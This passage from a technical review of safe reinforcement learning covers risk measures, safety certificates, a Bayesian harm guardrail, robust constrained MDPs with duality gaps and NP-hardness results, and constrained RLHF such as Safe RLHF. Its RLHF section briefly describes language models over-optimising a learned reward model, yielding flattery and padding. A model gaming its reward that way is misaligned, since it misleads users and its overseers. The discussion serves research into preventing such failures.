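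The argument for this method is that it needs fewer samples. With N episodes, the relative variance of an estimate based on counting violations scales as 1/(pN), where p is the probability of a violation. For CVaR it scales as 1/(αN), and for Cantelli as 1/(fN), where f is the share of episodes with any cost. If every episode has some cost, as with battery use, the Cantelli estimate stays stable however small α becomes. The method has no such advantage on the Fast route, where only accidents have a cost. There f is 0.02, so the mean and variance depend on the same few trips as every other estimate.

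The experiments allowed a violation probability of 2% and used 30 training runs per method. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot with a battery budget, PointGoal requires navigating around hazards, and IcyLake is a 4 by 4 grid with icy tiles. The table compares Canary with two other trust-region methods.

| Task | Method | Violation probability | Runs within 2% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
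| | CVaR | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | Counting violations | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | Counting violations | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | Counting violations | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary had the lowest violation probability in every task, but the probability still exceeded 2% in eight of its 90 runs. No run in EcoAnt or PointGoal satisfied the Cantelli constraint. Most were safe anyway because the bound is so loose that a policy can violate the constraint and still exceed the cost limit less than 2% of the time. There is no guarantee that this will hold in other tasks.

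The same runs provide evidence that costs were not normally distributed. At the end of training, the cost limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. Assuming a normal distribution would make the estimated probability of a violation about two million times too low in EcoAnt and 30,000 times too low in PointGoal.

### One number in place of a distribution

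Lee and colleagues do not learn a distribution. They use optimised certainty equivalents, a family of risk measures with the form

ρ(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[ g(C − ν) ] }.

The choice of g determines the risk measure. Setting g(u) = max(u, 0)/α gives Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, and setting g(u) = (e^(ηu) − 1)/η gives the exponential measure that Howard and Matheson used in 1972. In each case the algorithm has to learn only ν, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can find the policy for a fixed ν and λ.

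They prove that this separation leaves the optimal value unchanged if, for every ν in some interval around the best one, some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The delivery robot meets this condition if its CVaR limit is 10, since "always Slow" has a CVaR of 0. If the limit is 0, "always Slow" has no room to spare and the theorem does not apply, so a zero-tolerance rule needs a different method. Paternain and colleagues' bound on the duality gap for neural networks also applies here. Lee and colleagues leave open whether strong duality also holds when the algorithm optimises ν along with the policy.

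They also prove that their algorithm converges, though only to a point where small changes to ν bring no improvement. When the gradient estimates are noisy, the number of iterations needed to reach an error of ε grows like 1/ε⁸, so halving the error takes 256 times as many iterations. They trained simulated robots under a speed limit for up to 18 million steps. The learned ν ended up at the upper quantile of the robots' actual speeds, as the CVaR formula implies.

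### Certificates and fitted tails

SteinGate avoids estimating the tail. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, ask designers to specify an acceptable distribution of costs, the safe reference, and then test whether the agent's recent costs are consistent with it. Their certificate is the inequality

E_π[h(C)] ≤ E_ref[h(C)] + B · S(π, ref).

The function h scores harm, for example by rising from 0 to 1 as the cost approaches the budget. S is the Stein discrepancy between the two cost distributions, and B is a constant that depends on h and the reference.

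The discrepancy uses a property of smooth densities. If x has density q, and f is a smooth function for which q·f vanishes at both ends of the range, then

E[ f(x) (log q)′(x) + f′(x) ] = 0,

because the expression inside the average, multiplied by q, is the derivative of q·f. If the costs come from some other distribution, the average will differ from zero for some f. The discrepancy is the largest such difference among functions of limited size. A program can compute a version of it from pairs of sampled costs, without estimating the density of the agent's costs.

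Chemingui and colleagues divide each cost by the budget and cap the result at 1. This creates clusters at 0 and 1 that a smooth density cannot describe, so their reference gives each of those two values its own probability. Training then switches between increasing reward and reducing cost, much as CRPO does, depending on whether the certificate stays within the permitted risk. They report significantly fewer and milder violations during training on continuous-control benchmarks, with competitive returns.

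Capping hides differences in severity, since an accident with a cost of 100 and one with a cost of 10,000 both count as 1. In the general form of the inequality, S also grows when the agent's costs are *lower* than the reference, so an unusually safe policy can appear suspect. The test also relies on a sample, so the paper's guarantees hold only with high probability. For example, a batch of 100 trips on the Fast route has a 13% chance of containing no accident.

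Extreme value theory takes the opposite approach and fits the tail directly. Chemingui and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 that applies it to reinforcement learning. The standard result is that, for many distributions, costs above a high threshold u follow roughly the same family of curves:

P(C > u + x | C > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

In this formula, σ sets the scale and ξ determines how heavy the tail is. An algorithm can fit both to moderately bad episodes and then estimate how bad the very rare ones will be. Suppose that 5% of episodes have a cost above 50 and that σ is 20. Then one episode in a thousand has a cost above about 146 if ξ is 0.1, 199 if it is 0.3 and 293 if it is 0.5. A small error in ξ can therefore change the estimate a lot. Chemingui and colleagues call direct tail estimates brittle because the policy keeps changing while the algorithm fits them.

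Extrapolation also assumes that the worst episodes are more extreme versions of bad ones, which may be reasonable for floods or market losses. But on the Fast route, a trip costs either 0 or 100, so there are no intermediate costs to extrapolate from.

### Chance and ignorance

A quantile critic accounts for chance but not for model error, a distinction García and Fernández drew in 2015. It may predict a cost of 0 both after ten safe trips and after ten thousand, though only the second prediction has much evidence behind it. Recent papers call uncertainty due to chance aleatoric and uncertainty due to ignorance epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty is commonly estimated by training several critics from different starting points and measuring how much their predictions differ.

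Disagreement can justify more caution or more exploration. McCarthy and colleagues chose exploration because they found that too much caution can stop an agent from learning the safe solution. They adapted the maze of Greenberg and colleagues by adding costs and a limit of 5 on the CVaR of the cost at α = 0.05. The short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present. A guard is present in 15% of episodes, so the short path's mean cost is only 4.7, but its CVaR is 20. The long path always has a cost of 4, so it is the right choice. Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic often took neither path, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to it overestimating the long path's cost.

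Optimistic Risk-Averse Actor-Critic (ORAC) trains the final policy as before but collects data with a second policy that explores more. For each action, the second policy uses an upper estimate of the reward (the critics' mean plus a multiple of their disagreement) and a lower estimate of the CVaR. It shifts the agent's action towards high estimated reward and low estimated risk, within a limit on KL divergence. Cost gets less weight in that step if the lower CVaR estimate is under the budget, and more if it is over.

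When the guard was present in 15% of episodes, ORAC found the long path in all ten training runs, compared with six for the original method. When the guard was present in 10%, ORAC found it in eight runs and the original method in three. The researchers had to add a small bonus in one corner of the maze to draw agents towards the long path.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. In Safety-Gymnasium's PointGoal task, with a limit of 10 on the average cost of the worst half of episodes, ORAC raised the return from 33.8 to 34.2. In PointButton, it reduced that average cost from 11.9, which broke the limit, to 9.6. When the limit applied to the worst quarter of episodes instead, both methods exceeded it, ORAC by more (12.7 against 11.4). Most of these differences are within the spread between runs. In a simulation of a building that has to survive power cuts, ORAC stayed within its cost limit and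 lost about 8% less reward than the original method.

ORAC corrects overestimates of risk by trying the action and observing the result. If the action is as risky as estimated, the agent incurs the cost. McCarthy and colleagues do not claim that training is safe.

### A bound across possible worlds

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses probability theory to handle ignorance about the world. It considers a guardrail, a program that checks each proposed action and blocks it if the probability of harm may be too high. That probability depends on which theory of the world is true, so the guardrail assigns each theory a prior probability and updates it as data arrive.

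Suppose the accident probability on the Fast route is 0.02 under one theory, which has a prior of 0.9, and 0.2 under another, which has a prior of 0.1. The guardrail should block any action with a harm probability above 0.05. The average over the two theories is 0.038, so a guardrail that uses the average allows Fast from the start. If the second theory is true, one trip in five ends in an accident. A more cautious guardrail uses the highest harm probability among all theories that remain plausible.

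The difficulty is to decide when the guardrail may discard a theory. The bound relies on a fact about the true theory, τ*. As data arrive, its posterior probability can fall by bad luck, but it rarely falls far. If τ* is true, the expected value of 1/P(τ* | data) never rises from one observation to the next. A positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory stays above δ times its prior at all times, and

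P(harm | a, τ*) ≤ max P(harm | a, τ) over all theories with P(τ | data) ≥ δ P(τ).

With δ = 0.05, the guardrail must keep the dangerous theory until its posterior falls below 0.005, which takes 16 safe trips in a row. If the dangerous theory is true, the probability of such a run is 2.8%, which is within the permitted 5%. But a guardrail that blocks Fast also prevents those 16 trips, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a simulator or trips under human supervision.

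The paper tests such guardrails on a simulated bandit, a repeated choice among options with unknown rewards, in which some choices can cause an explosion that ends the episode. The guardrails compared include one that averages over theories and one that uses the true probabilities. A more cautious bound allows fewer explosions but blocks more harmless choices, which lowers reward. The plausibility cut-off controls this trade-off. With a high cut-off, the guardrail discards theories early and may miss a real danger, but with a low one, a far-fetched theory can block useful actions for a long time.

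The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list and a definition of harm that can be evaluated under each theory. It also requires exact posterior probabilities, which nobody can compute for a model detailed enough to describe a street or a hospital.

### Optimisation seeks out underestimated risk

The main objection to learned risk estimators is that optimising a policy under a constraint favours actions with high reward and low estimated risk, so it tends to select actions whose risk has been underestimated. This happens even if the estimator's errors average zero. Suppose 100 actions all have a true CVaR of 40 against a limit of 20, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. Each action has only a 2.3% chance of appearing safe, but the chance that at least one does is 90%. If all the safe alternatives earn less, the policy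 will then choose an unsafe action.

The Gaussian critic's failure in Safety Gym fits this pattern, although the rough budget conversion may also have contributed. Learned reward models have the same weakness when language models train against them.

Pessimistic critics are one way to address this problem. If the algorithm adds two standard deviations, or 20, to every estimate, the chance that any of the 100 unsafe actions passes drops to 0.3%. But an action with a true CVaR of 10, well within the limit, now passes only 16% of the time. This method also assumes that the size of the critic's errors can be estimated accurately. ORAC's critics all learn from the same experience, and if it never includes the guard, they will agree on the wrong answer.

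Using a certificate means relying on a theorem's assumptions instead of on the critic. Canary's bound on violations during training leaves out errors in the estimated mean, variance and advantages, which are the errors a policy could exploit. Repeated checks also weaken a certificate. If it wrongly passes an unsafe policy 5% of the time, and training submits 100 such policies with independent errors, at least one will almost certainly pass. The Bayesian bound handles repetition better because it holds for all actions and at all times together. It depends only on whether the true theory is still among the plausible ones, which a search over actions cannot change. Its weaknesses are the list of theories and the approximate posteriors that any practical version would have to use.

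The simplest response is for the designers to fix the policy and run new episodes, so that the errors that led to its selection have no influence on the result. The test environment must be the same as in deployment, and someone has to bear the consequences of any accidents. Showing with 95% confidence that the accident probability is below 1% also takes 299 trips without an accident, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the robot fails and the designers continue training until a later policy passes, the test has become part of the selection, and the final policy may have passed by luck.

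## From 2020: limits that must hold under the worst model

The delivery robot's half-and-half policy meets its budget of 1 only if the accident probability on the Fast route is no higher than 0.02. At 0.05, its expected cost is 2.5. Since 2020, researchers have tried to prevent this by requiring the limit to hold under every model in the uncertainty set. The robust constrained problem is

maximise over π min_{P∈U} J_r(π; P) subject to max_{P∈U} J_c(π; P) ≤ d.

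Suppose the accident probability may be anything from 0.01 to 0.05. The reward does not depend on accidents, so a robot that takes Fast with probability p still earns 6 + 4p. Its worst expected cost is now 5p, and a budget of 1 allows p = 0.2. The price of this protection depends on how high the accident probability might be:

| Highest plausible accident probability | Share of Fast | Reward |
|---|---|---|
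| 0.02 | 50% | 8 |
| 0.027 | 37% | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 6.8 |

The last two rows correspond to 40 accidents in 2,000 trips and 4 accidents in 200, so ten times as much data recovers more than half of the lost reward. If the true probability is 0.02, the robot in the last row has an expected cost of 0.4 and leaves most of its budget unused.

With a rectangular set, a given policy is easy to check because robust dynamic programming computes its worst return and worst cost separately. Finding the best policy is much harder, because dynamic programming does not handle limits on expected cost well, as Haviv's example showed, and the linear program for constrained problems requires a single transition model. These difficulties left policy gradients on a Lagrangian as the main option, as Kitamura and colleagues explain.

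### The robust primal-dual loop

Russel and colleagues (2020), Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) and Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) all used a Lagrangian with worst-case values:

L(π, λ) = min_P J_r(π; P) − λ ( max_P J_c(π; P) − d ).

Russel and colleagues replaced the ordinary values in the standard policy gradient formula with estimates of the robust values. According to Ma and colleagues, Wang and colleagues objected that these updates do not follow the true gradient of the robust return, because the worst model changes with the policy. The correct formula also weights each state by how often the agent visits it under the worst model. Wang and colleagues corrected the updates and built a robust version of the primal-dual loop, which raises λ when the *worst* expected cost exceeds the budget, but they assumed strong duality.

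That assumption holds for the delivery robot. The best response to λ is either "always Slow", with L = 6 + λ, or "always Fast", with L = 10 − 4λ. The larger of the two is lowest at λ = 0.8, where both equal 6.8, which is also the constrained optimum. This works because an accident probability of 0.05 is the worst case for cost and does not affect reward.

### When reward and cost have different worst models

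When reward and cost have different worst models, they no longer merge into one linear function, so the usual proof of strong duality fails. Ma and colleagues showed that strong duality itself can fail, using a counterexample with two states and two actions.

We can read it as a robot that must have regular inspections. It earns 1 for each step at work and nothing for a step under inspection, after which it returns to work. At each working step it requests an inspection with probability q, and the workshop grants a request with an unknown probability m between 0.25 and 0.75. The robot therefore leaves work with probability x = qm. With γ = 0.5, the discounted time at work, W, satisfies

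W = 1 + ½ [ (1 − x) W + x × ½ W ], so W = 4 / (2 + x),

and the discounted time under inspection is I = 2x / (2 + x). The two always add up to 2, the discounted number of steps. The limit requires I to be at least 0.1.

The worst model for work is the one in which the workshop grants most requests, with m = 0.75. The worst model for inspections has m = 0.25.

| Requests, q | Worst time at work | Worst time under inspection |
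|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 |

The best permitted policy, in the middle row, has a return of 1.727. At λ = 2.45, "never request" and "always request" tie with a Lagrangian value of 1.755. No other λ gives a lower maximum, so the duality gap is about 0.027. If m were known, the gap would disappear, because W and I would add up to 2 and the three policies would lie on a straight line.

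Ma and colleagues' own numerical example uses a limit of 1 instead of 0.1. No policy can meet that limit with these probabilities, because the worst-case time under inspection is at most 0.222, so the 21/22 gap they report is not meaningful. Their formulas do show a gap for limits that some policy can meet.

Even with a gap of only 0.027, an algorithm that maximises L chooses a robot that skips all inspections, or one that requests them constantly, over the best permitted policy. Ma and colleagues note that a gap does not by itself rule out the convergence of a primal-dual algorithm. However, the gap removes the usual reason for expecting convergence.

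### One coin toss at the start

Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues (2024) had proved strong duality for the same kind of problem. Ma and colleagues say the two results do not conflict because the earlier paper considered a different set of policies.

The inspection robot shows how a larger policy set can close the gap. Suppose the robot tosses a biased coin once, at the start of the episode, and then either never requests an inspection (probability 0.55) or always requests one (probability 0.45). Its worst time under inspection is 0.45 × 0.222 = 0.1, and its worst time at work is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 1.455 = 1.755, which equals the dual value. In general, the model cannot depend on the result of the toss, so a mixture's worst return is at least the weighted average of the separate worst returns, and its worst cost is at most the weighted average of the separate worst costs. The problem therefore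 becomes convex, as it is when the model is known.

Gaining the extra 0.027 means that the robot has no inspection in 55% of episodes and that the limit holds only on average over the toss. A firm that installs one policy permanently, or an inspector who looks at a single robot, would not regard that as meeting the limit.

### A method without multipliers

Ma and colleagues avoid the Lagrangian. Their algorithm, RRPO, extends CRPO, which switches between increasing the return and reducing the cost. RRPO uses worst-case estimates of both and also keeps a record of the best return so far. In each iteration there are three cases:

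- If the policy breaks a limit by more than a tolerance δ, RRPO changes it to reduce that violation.
- If the policy is within the limits but its return is more than δ below the record, RRPO changes it to raise the return.
- If the policy passes both tests, RRPO stores it and sets the record to its return.

CRPO outputs a policy drawn at random from those that passed, while RRPO outputs the one it stored. This made the final return much less variable in Ma and colleagues' tests on a simulated runner. They also trained both algorithms, without slipping, on a small grid with a short path and a longer, safer one. CRPO learned the short path, which can break the limit when the floor is slippery, and RRPO learned the long one.

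The theory bounds the expected loss of return after T iterations by a term that shrinks like 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the diameter of the uncertainty set. This diameter is the largest total variation distance between any two models' probabilities for the same action, and for the Fast route it is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. The tolerance δ contains a similar term, so the policy may also exceed its limits by an amount proportional to c, however long it trains. The first version of the paper left c out, and reviewers' comments led to the correction. The correction matters because the guarantee is now weakest when the model is most uncertain, which is when designers most need robustness.

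### The epigraph method and its erratum

Kitamura and colleagues had proposed another way to avoid the Lagrangian, and for a time it seemed to solve the problem. They first showed that, besides duality, the Lagrangian approach faces another obstacle: even at the right λ, the gradients of return and cost can cancel at a bad policy, where a gradient method then stops. For any γ, they constructed a problem with two models in which such a policy falls short of the best Lagrangian value by at least 3γ/16 of the largest possible return, or about 17% when γ = 0.9.

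Their remedy is the epigraph form, a standard device that turns the objective into one more constraint. The algorithm sets a target return b and looks for the policy that comes closest to meeting the target and the budget together:

Δ(b) = min over π of max{ b − min_P J_r(π; P), max_P J_c(π; P) − d }.

The algorithm raises the target if Δ(b) is zero or negative, since some policy then meets both the target and the budget, and lowers it otherwise. For the delivery robot, with an accident probability of up to 0.05, a search between 6 and 10 starts at b = 8. The best compromise there is p = ⅓, which misses both the target and the budget by 0.67. A target of 7 also fails, 6.5 and 6.75 succeed, and the search converges to 6.8.

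The algorithm computes Δ(b) by following the gradient of whichever shortfall is larger, so it never adds two conflicting gradients. Kitamura and colleagues claimed that this method cannot get stuck at a suboptimal point if episodes can start in any state. From this they derived the first guarantee of finding a near-optimal policy for the robust constrained problem, with a number of policy evaluations proportional to 1/ε⁴.

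According to an erratum that now opens the paper, both the proof and the main guarantee are wrong. The error concerns policies for which several models tie as the worst. Suppose the gradient is +1 under one of these models and −1 under another. Each gradient gives a direction of improvement under its own model, but their average is 0 and gives none. The proof treated the set of gradients as interchangeable with the set of their averages. Reducing only the larger shortfall does not help in a tie, because each step makes the other shortfall the larger one.

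The erratum does not list the epigraph form or the search over targets among the errors, and both remain usable if another method can compute Δ(b). The experimental results also remain valid. On randomly generated problems with five limits, the method quickly found low-cost policies that met the limits, while the Lagrangian method failed to do so in some settings. This shows that the trap need not be common in random problems, but it could still occur in a particular one.

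### Why the search can fail, and why no fast method can replace it

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that both the claim and its proof are wrong. The same is true of an earlier theorem by Wang and colleagues (2023) on robust problems without limits. The paper's counterexample has three states, two actions and two possible models. The policy that always takes the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and the policy that always takes the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Every small change to the second policy makes it worse, so a gradient method that starts there and takes small steps never reaches the first.

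A variation on the delivery robot shows how this can happen. The robot has to pass two junctions, A and B, and A comes first in one model while B comes first in the other. Turning off costs 5 at the first junction and 10 at the second, and going straight on at both costs 1. One trip in ten begins at the second junction. Under both models, a robot that always turns off has an expected cost of 5.5, and one that always goes straight on has a cost of 1. But if the robot that always turns off begins going straight on at A a tenth of the time, its expected cost rises to 5.95 in the model where A comes first. The same happens with B in the other model, and if the robot makes the change at both junctions, its expected cost is 5.78 under either model. With a single known model, the robot would learn to go straight on at the second junction, and then at the first. With two models, any small change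 that lowers the cost under one raises it under the other, so the policy has to change a great deal before the cost falls under both.

*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) had already constructed a similar trap in a three-stage problem with no limits.

A better algorithm cannot remove the difficulty in general. Kitamura and colleagues prove that even a near-optimal policy can be NP-hard to find, by a reduction from 3-SAT, a puzzle with a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables and requires at least one of them to have a given value, true or false. In a control problem, each variable can be a junction where a robot turns left for true or right for false. Each model leads the robot through the three junctions in one condition, and the robot has an accident if all three turns are wrong. A policy that avoids accidents under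 every model therefore solves the puzzle. The theorem goes further than this example because it also covers policies that are only roughly optimal. With γ = 0.9 and total costs between 0 and 10, finding a policy within 3.6 of the best can be NP-hard.

In that result the models form an arbitrary finite list. Without limits, a set that is rectangular by state and action avoids the problem, because nature's choices in different states do not depend on one another. With several limits the problem returns, because nature can also choose which limit to attack, and that single choice applies to the whole task. Kitamura and colleagues prove that, even with a rectangular set of transition models, solving the robust constrained problem and deciding whether *any* policy meets all the limits are both NP-hard. Their result allows any finite number of cost functions, so it does not show that problems with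 a single limit are hard.

NP-hardness concerns the most difficult cases, so many practical problems may be easy. The difficulty also lies in finding a policy. In these problems, a program can efficiently compute the worst return and worst cost of a given policy, so designers can still verify one found by an unreliable method, although they cannot tell how much return a better policy might have earned.

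### Which guarantees survive

Kitamura and colleagues give two conditions, either of which ensures that gradient steps reach a near-optimal policy, provided that episodes can start in any state:

- Every policy has only one worst transition model.
- Among a policy's worst models, one gives the highest future cost for every state and action at once.

Problems with known transitions and uncertain costs, including ordinary CMDPs, satisfy the first condition. Sets that are rectangular by state and action satisfy the second if there are no additional limits. Designers can also make the worst model unique by penalising departures from the nominal model, but this softens the problem being solved. For sets that are rectangular only by state, the question is open, though Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that the guarantee holds. Even where the guarantee holds, the bound on the number of steps contains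 the factor 1/(1 − γ)¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ when γ = 0.9.

Ma and colleagues' result for RRPO is compatible with the hardness theorem because its guarantee allows for the error proportional to c. Compatibility is less clear for the method in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025). In this method, the agent updates its policy and nature updates the model in turn. Both use mirror descent, which takes gradient steps while penalising distance from the previous policy or model. The error in the robust Lagrangian falls like 1/T with exact gradients and like 1/T^(1/3) with sampled episodes.

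This Lagrangian takes the worst case over a single model for return and cost together. For a fixed λ, it is therefore an ordinary robust problem with one combined reward, which is tractable for rectangular sets. To relate this to the constrained problem, Bossens and Nitanda assume Slater's condition, which says that under every model, some policy stays strictly within the limits. They state that this implies a zero duality gap.

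The inspection robot is a counterexample to that step. Slater's condition holds, because a robot that always requests inspections spends at least 0.222 under inspection, well above the required 0.1. W and I add up to 2 in any one model, so at λ = 1 the Lagrangian is 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 for every policy. No λ gives a lower dual value, although the best policy within the limit earns 1.727. The gap is therefore about six times as large as with separate worst models. Convergence of the Lagrangian does not show that the final policy is the best one within the robust limit. In Bossens and Nitanda's experiments, the method nevertheless achieved a higher return after penalties than robust versions of standard algorithms, on average and in the worst case.

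Ganguly, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in a paper in the NeurIPS proceedings, replace the search over targets with one fixed problem. Let the worst-case loss be the amount by which the return falls short of the highest conceivable one. Their method minimises

max{ worst-case loss / β, worst-case cost − d }

for a large β. For the delivery robot the loss is 4 − 4p. With β = 10, the solution is p = 0.26, which exceeds the budget by 0.30, and with β = 100 it is p = 0.206, which exceeds it by 0.03. In general, the solution's return is at least as high as that of the best permitted policy, and a large enough β makes the violation as small as the designers like.

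This comparison between the two solutions is simple to prove, and the hardness theorem does not affect it. Finding the solution can still be hard, because the formula has the same form as Δ(b) and can have the same traps. Ganguly and colleagues also give a convergence rate for finite problems. Unless every NP problem has a fast solution, such a rate can guarantee a near-optimal policy only under conditions that exclude the hard cases.

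### Limits on the peak

An expected total can hide one dangerous moment. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the highest cost in an episode instead. Their critic learns it with a recursion that, leaving discounting aside, is

V_peak(s) = max{ c(s), E[ V_peak(s′) ] }.

With this limit, a duality gap can appear even when the model is known. In the paper's example, an agent may stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5, and then face the same choice again. The limit on the expected peak is 0.4 and γ is 0.9. An agent that continues with probability 0.8 each time meets the limit and earns 25.7, but the dual value is 64.8. The gap arises because continuing a second time does not raise the peak, yet a memoryless policy that must sometimes stop at the first step also risks stopping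 at every later one. As with the inspection robot, randomising once at the start closes the gap. An agent that chooses then to continue forever, with probability 0.8, or otherwise to stop at once has the same expected peak and earns 64.8.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the formula with β and train a neural network on whichever of its two terms is larger. To allow for model errors, they penalise the size of the critic's weights in each update, which corresponds to a particular kind of uncertainty set. They also vary gravity at random during training.

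The first test is CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. Leaving the safe zone has a cost of at least 1, an early fall has a cost of 10, and the limit on the peak cost is 2. The robust agent trained with random changes in gravity with a standard deviation of 0.5. When tested with changes four times as large, it finished with a peak cost of zero. An agent trained with the same formula but constant gravity also stayed below 2, while the primal-dual agent exceeded the limit. The second test is a simulated two-legged runner whose cost is the amount by which its largest torque exceeds 0.5, with a limit of 0.1. All methods were safe in training. Under changed gravity, the robust agent again stayed below the limit and had the highest reward.

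The comparison somewhat favours the new method. On the runner, the primal-dual agent had a limit on total cost, not peak cost, and the robust agent had trained with larger changes in gravity than those in the test (a standard deviation of 2.0 against 1.5). Changing gravity at random is also not the same as searching for its worst value.

Like Rao and colleagues' safety critic, the recursion averages over possible next states, so it can understate rare accidents. On the Fast route it gives an expected peak of 2, or 5 under the worst model, so a limit of 10 would permit every trip even though an accident costs 100. The formula equals the true peak only when nothing is random.

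### Disturbances that build up

In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider an adversary that falsifies the agent's observations and whose successive errors are linked. If p_t is the error at step t, the adversary must satisfy

‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖ ≤ ε_t, where ε_t = ε_{t−1} + α ‖p_{t−1}‖.

The error cannot jump, but the permitted change grows with the errors so far, until the error reaches a fixed maximum. Suppose the robot's floor sensor starts with no error, the first permitted change is 0.01 and α is 0.5. Over four steps, the error can grow to 0.01, 0.025, 0.053 and 0.106. A lens that slowly gets dirty behaves more like this than like independent noise, and a filter that rejects sudden changes would not catch it.

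For safety, Xu and colleagues train a critic on the worst cost that false observations could cause. Its target is

c + γ max over a′ of Q_c(s′, a′),

where a′ ranges over all the actions the policy might take if its observation of s′ were wrong by up to the maximum. As in the work on observation penalties, convex relaxation supplies these actions without a trained adversary. The policy then has to keep this worst-case cost within the budget. Their training formula has a minimum in place of this maximum, apparently a misprint, since the definition of the critic has the maximum.

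The critic allows for the largest error at every step, so it covers both gradual attacks and sudden ones that the adversary could not carry out. Its estimate is therefore cautious in the same way as one based on a rectangular set. The link over time matters only for the other half of the method, which protects the reward. Xu and colleagues add two training constraints for this, one to weaken the correlation between successive rewards and one to keep them unpredictable, so that an attacker cannot learn a pattern from past rewards. This should help against an attacker who studies the agent, but not against sensor faults such as a dirty lens.

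In the best results from four simulated tasks, the method reportedly reduced cost under linked attacks by a factor of 190.77 and increased reward by a factor of 1.34. The cost ratio is a poor measure of the size of the improvement, because dividing by a cost close to zero can produce a large ratio even when the reduction is small.

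## From 2022: limits and regularisers in the training of language models

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt and the text so far are the state, the next token is the action, and π(y | x) is the probability of the whole reply y to the prompt x. Nobody has a formula for a good reply, so developers learn the reward from people's judgements. The transition model is certain, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the uncertainty is in the reward.

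### A learned reward and a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the standard method after Ouyang and colleagues applied it to large language models in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good replies, and the result serves as the reference policy. People then compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns scores that predict their choices:

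P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

A lead of 2 points means that about 88% of people would choose the first reply. In the last stage, reinforcement learning maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The best policy has a closed form, the one that gave the delivery robot an 85.8% share of Fast:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β).

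Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective shows why. For each prompt, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), which is highest when π equals π*.

The penalty guards against errors in the reward model, which has learned only from replies much like those of the reference policy. Hahami and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues, who found that as training continues, the reward model's score diverges from that of a stronger "gold" model. Typical signs in the replies are flattery and padding. Suppose the reward model overrates one bad reply by 5 points, and the reference policy gives that reply once in 100,000 times. With β = 1, the reply becomes at most e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely, so its probability is at most about 0.15%. With β = 0.25, the limit rises to e²⁰, and the policy gives almost no other reply.

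Many developers choose a target for the divergence and adjust β during training to meet it. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) raises β when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below, by up to 2% per update. β then works like a Lagrange multiplier for a limit on divergence. Neither a fixed β nor an adjusted one protects against harmful replies that the reference policy already gives often.

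### Safe RLHF

When one score covers both helpfulness and harm, a useful answer to a dangerous question gains on one count and loses on the other. Dai and colleagues separated the two in Safe RLHF (2023). People compare replies for helpfulness and, separately, for harmfulness. The first set of comparisons trains a reward model, and the second trains a cost model c(x, y), whose score is positive for unsafe replies and negative for safe ones. The training problem is a CMDP with a KL penalty:

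maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ d.

Safe RLHF solves it with the primal-dual loop, using PPO for the policy.

Safe RLHF has since become the usual baseline. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, on BeaverTails, a public set of such comparisons. The share of safe replies rose from 55% for the reference policy to 93% with Safe RLHF. The same cost model supplied the training signal and scored the replies, so these figures measure how well the training satisfied the cost model.

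Chaudhary and colleagues object that safe replies can offset harmful ones in the average. The effect is stronger here than for the delivery robot, whose costs cannot fall below zero. If nine replies in ten score −20 and the tenth scores +50, the average is −13, which satisfies an upper limit of −10.

Yaswanth Chittepu and colleagues first addressed a different weakness, the uncertainty in the measured average. Their HC-RLHF (2025) provides a high-confidence guarantee that the expected cost is within the limit, using the "Seldonian" framework that Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2019. Such methods release a model only if it passes a statistical test on data kept out of training. If the limit is 0 and the average cost of 1,000 test replies is −0.5, with a standard deviation of 10, the 95% upper confidence bound on the average is 0.02, so the model fails. With 2,000 replies and the same average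 and standard deviation, the bound is −0.13 and the model passes. The guarantee still concerns an average, so safe replies can offset harmful ones.

### A fixed penalty that stops at the limit

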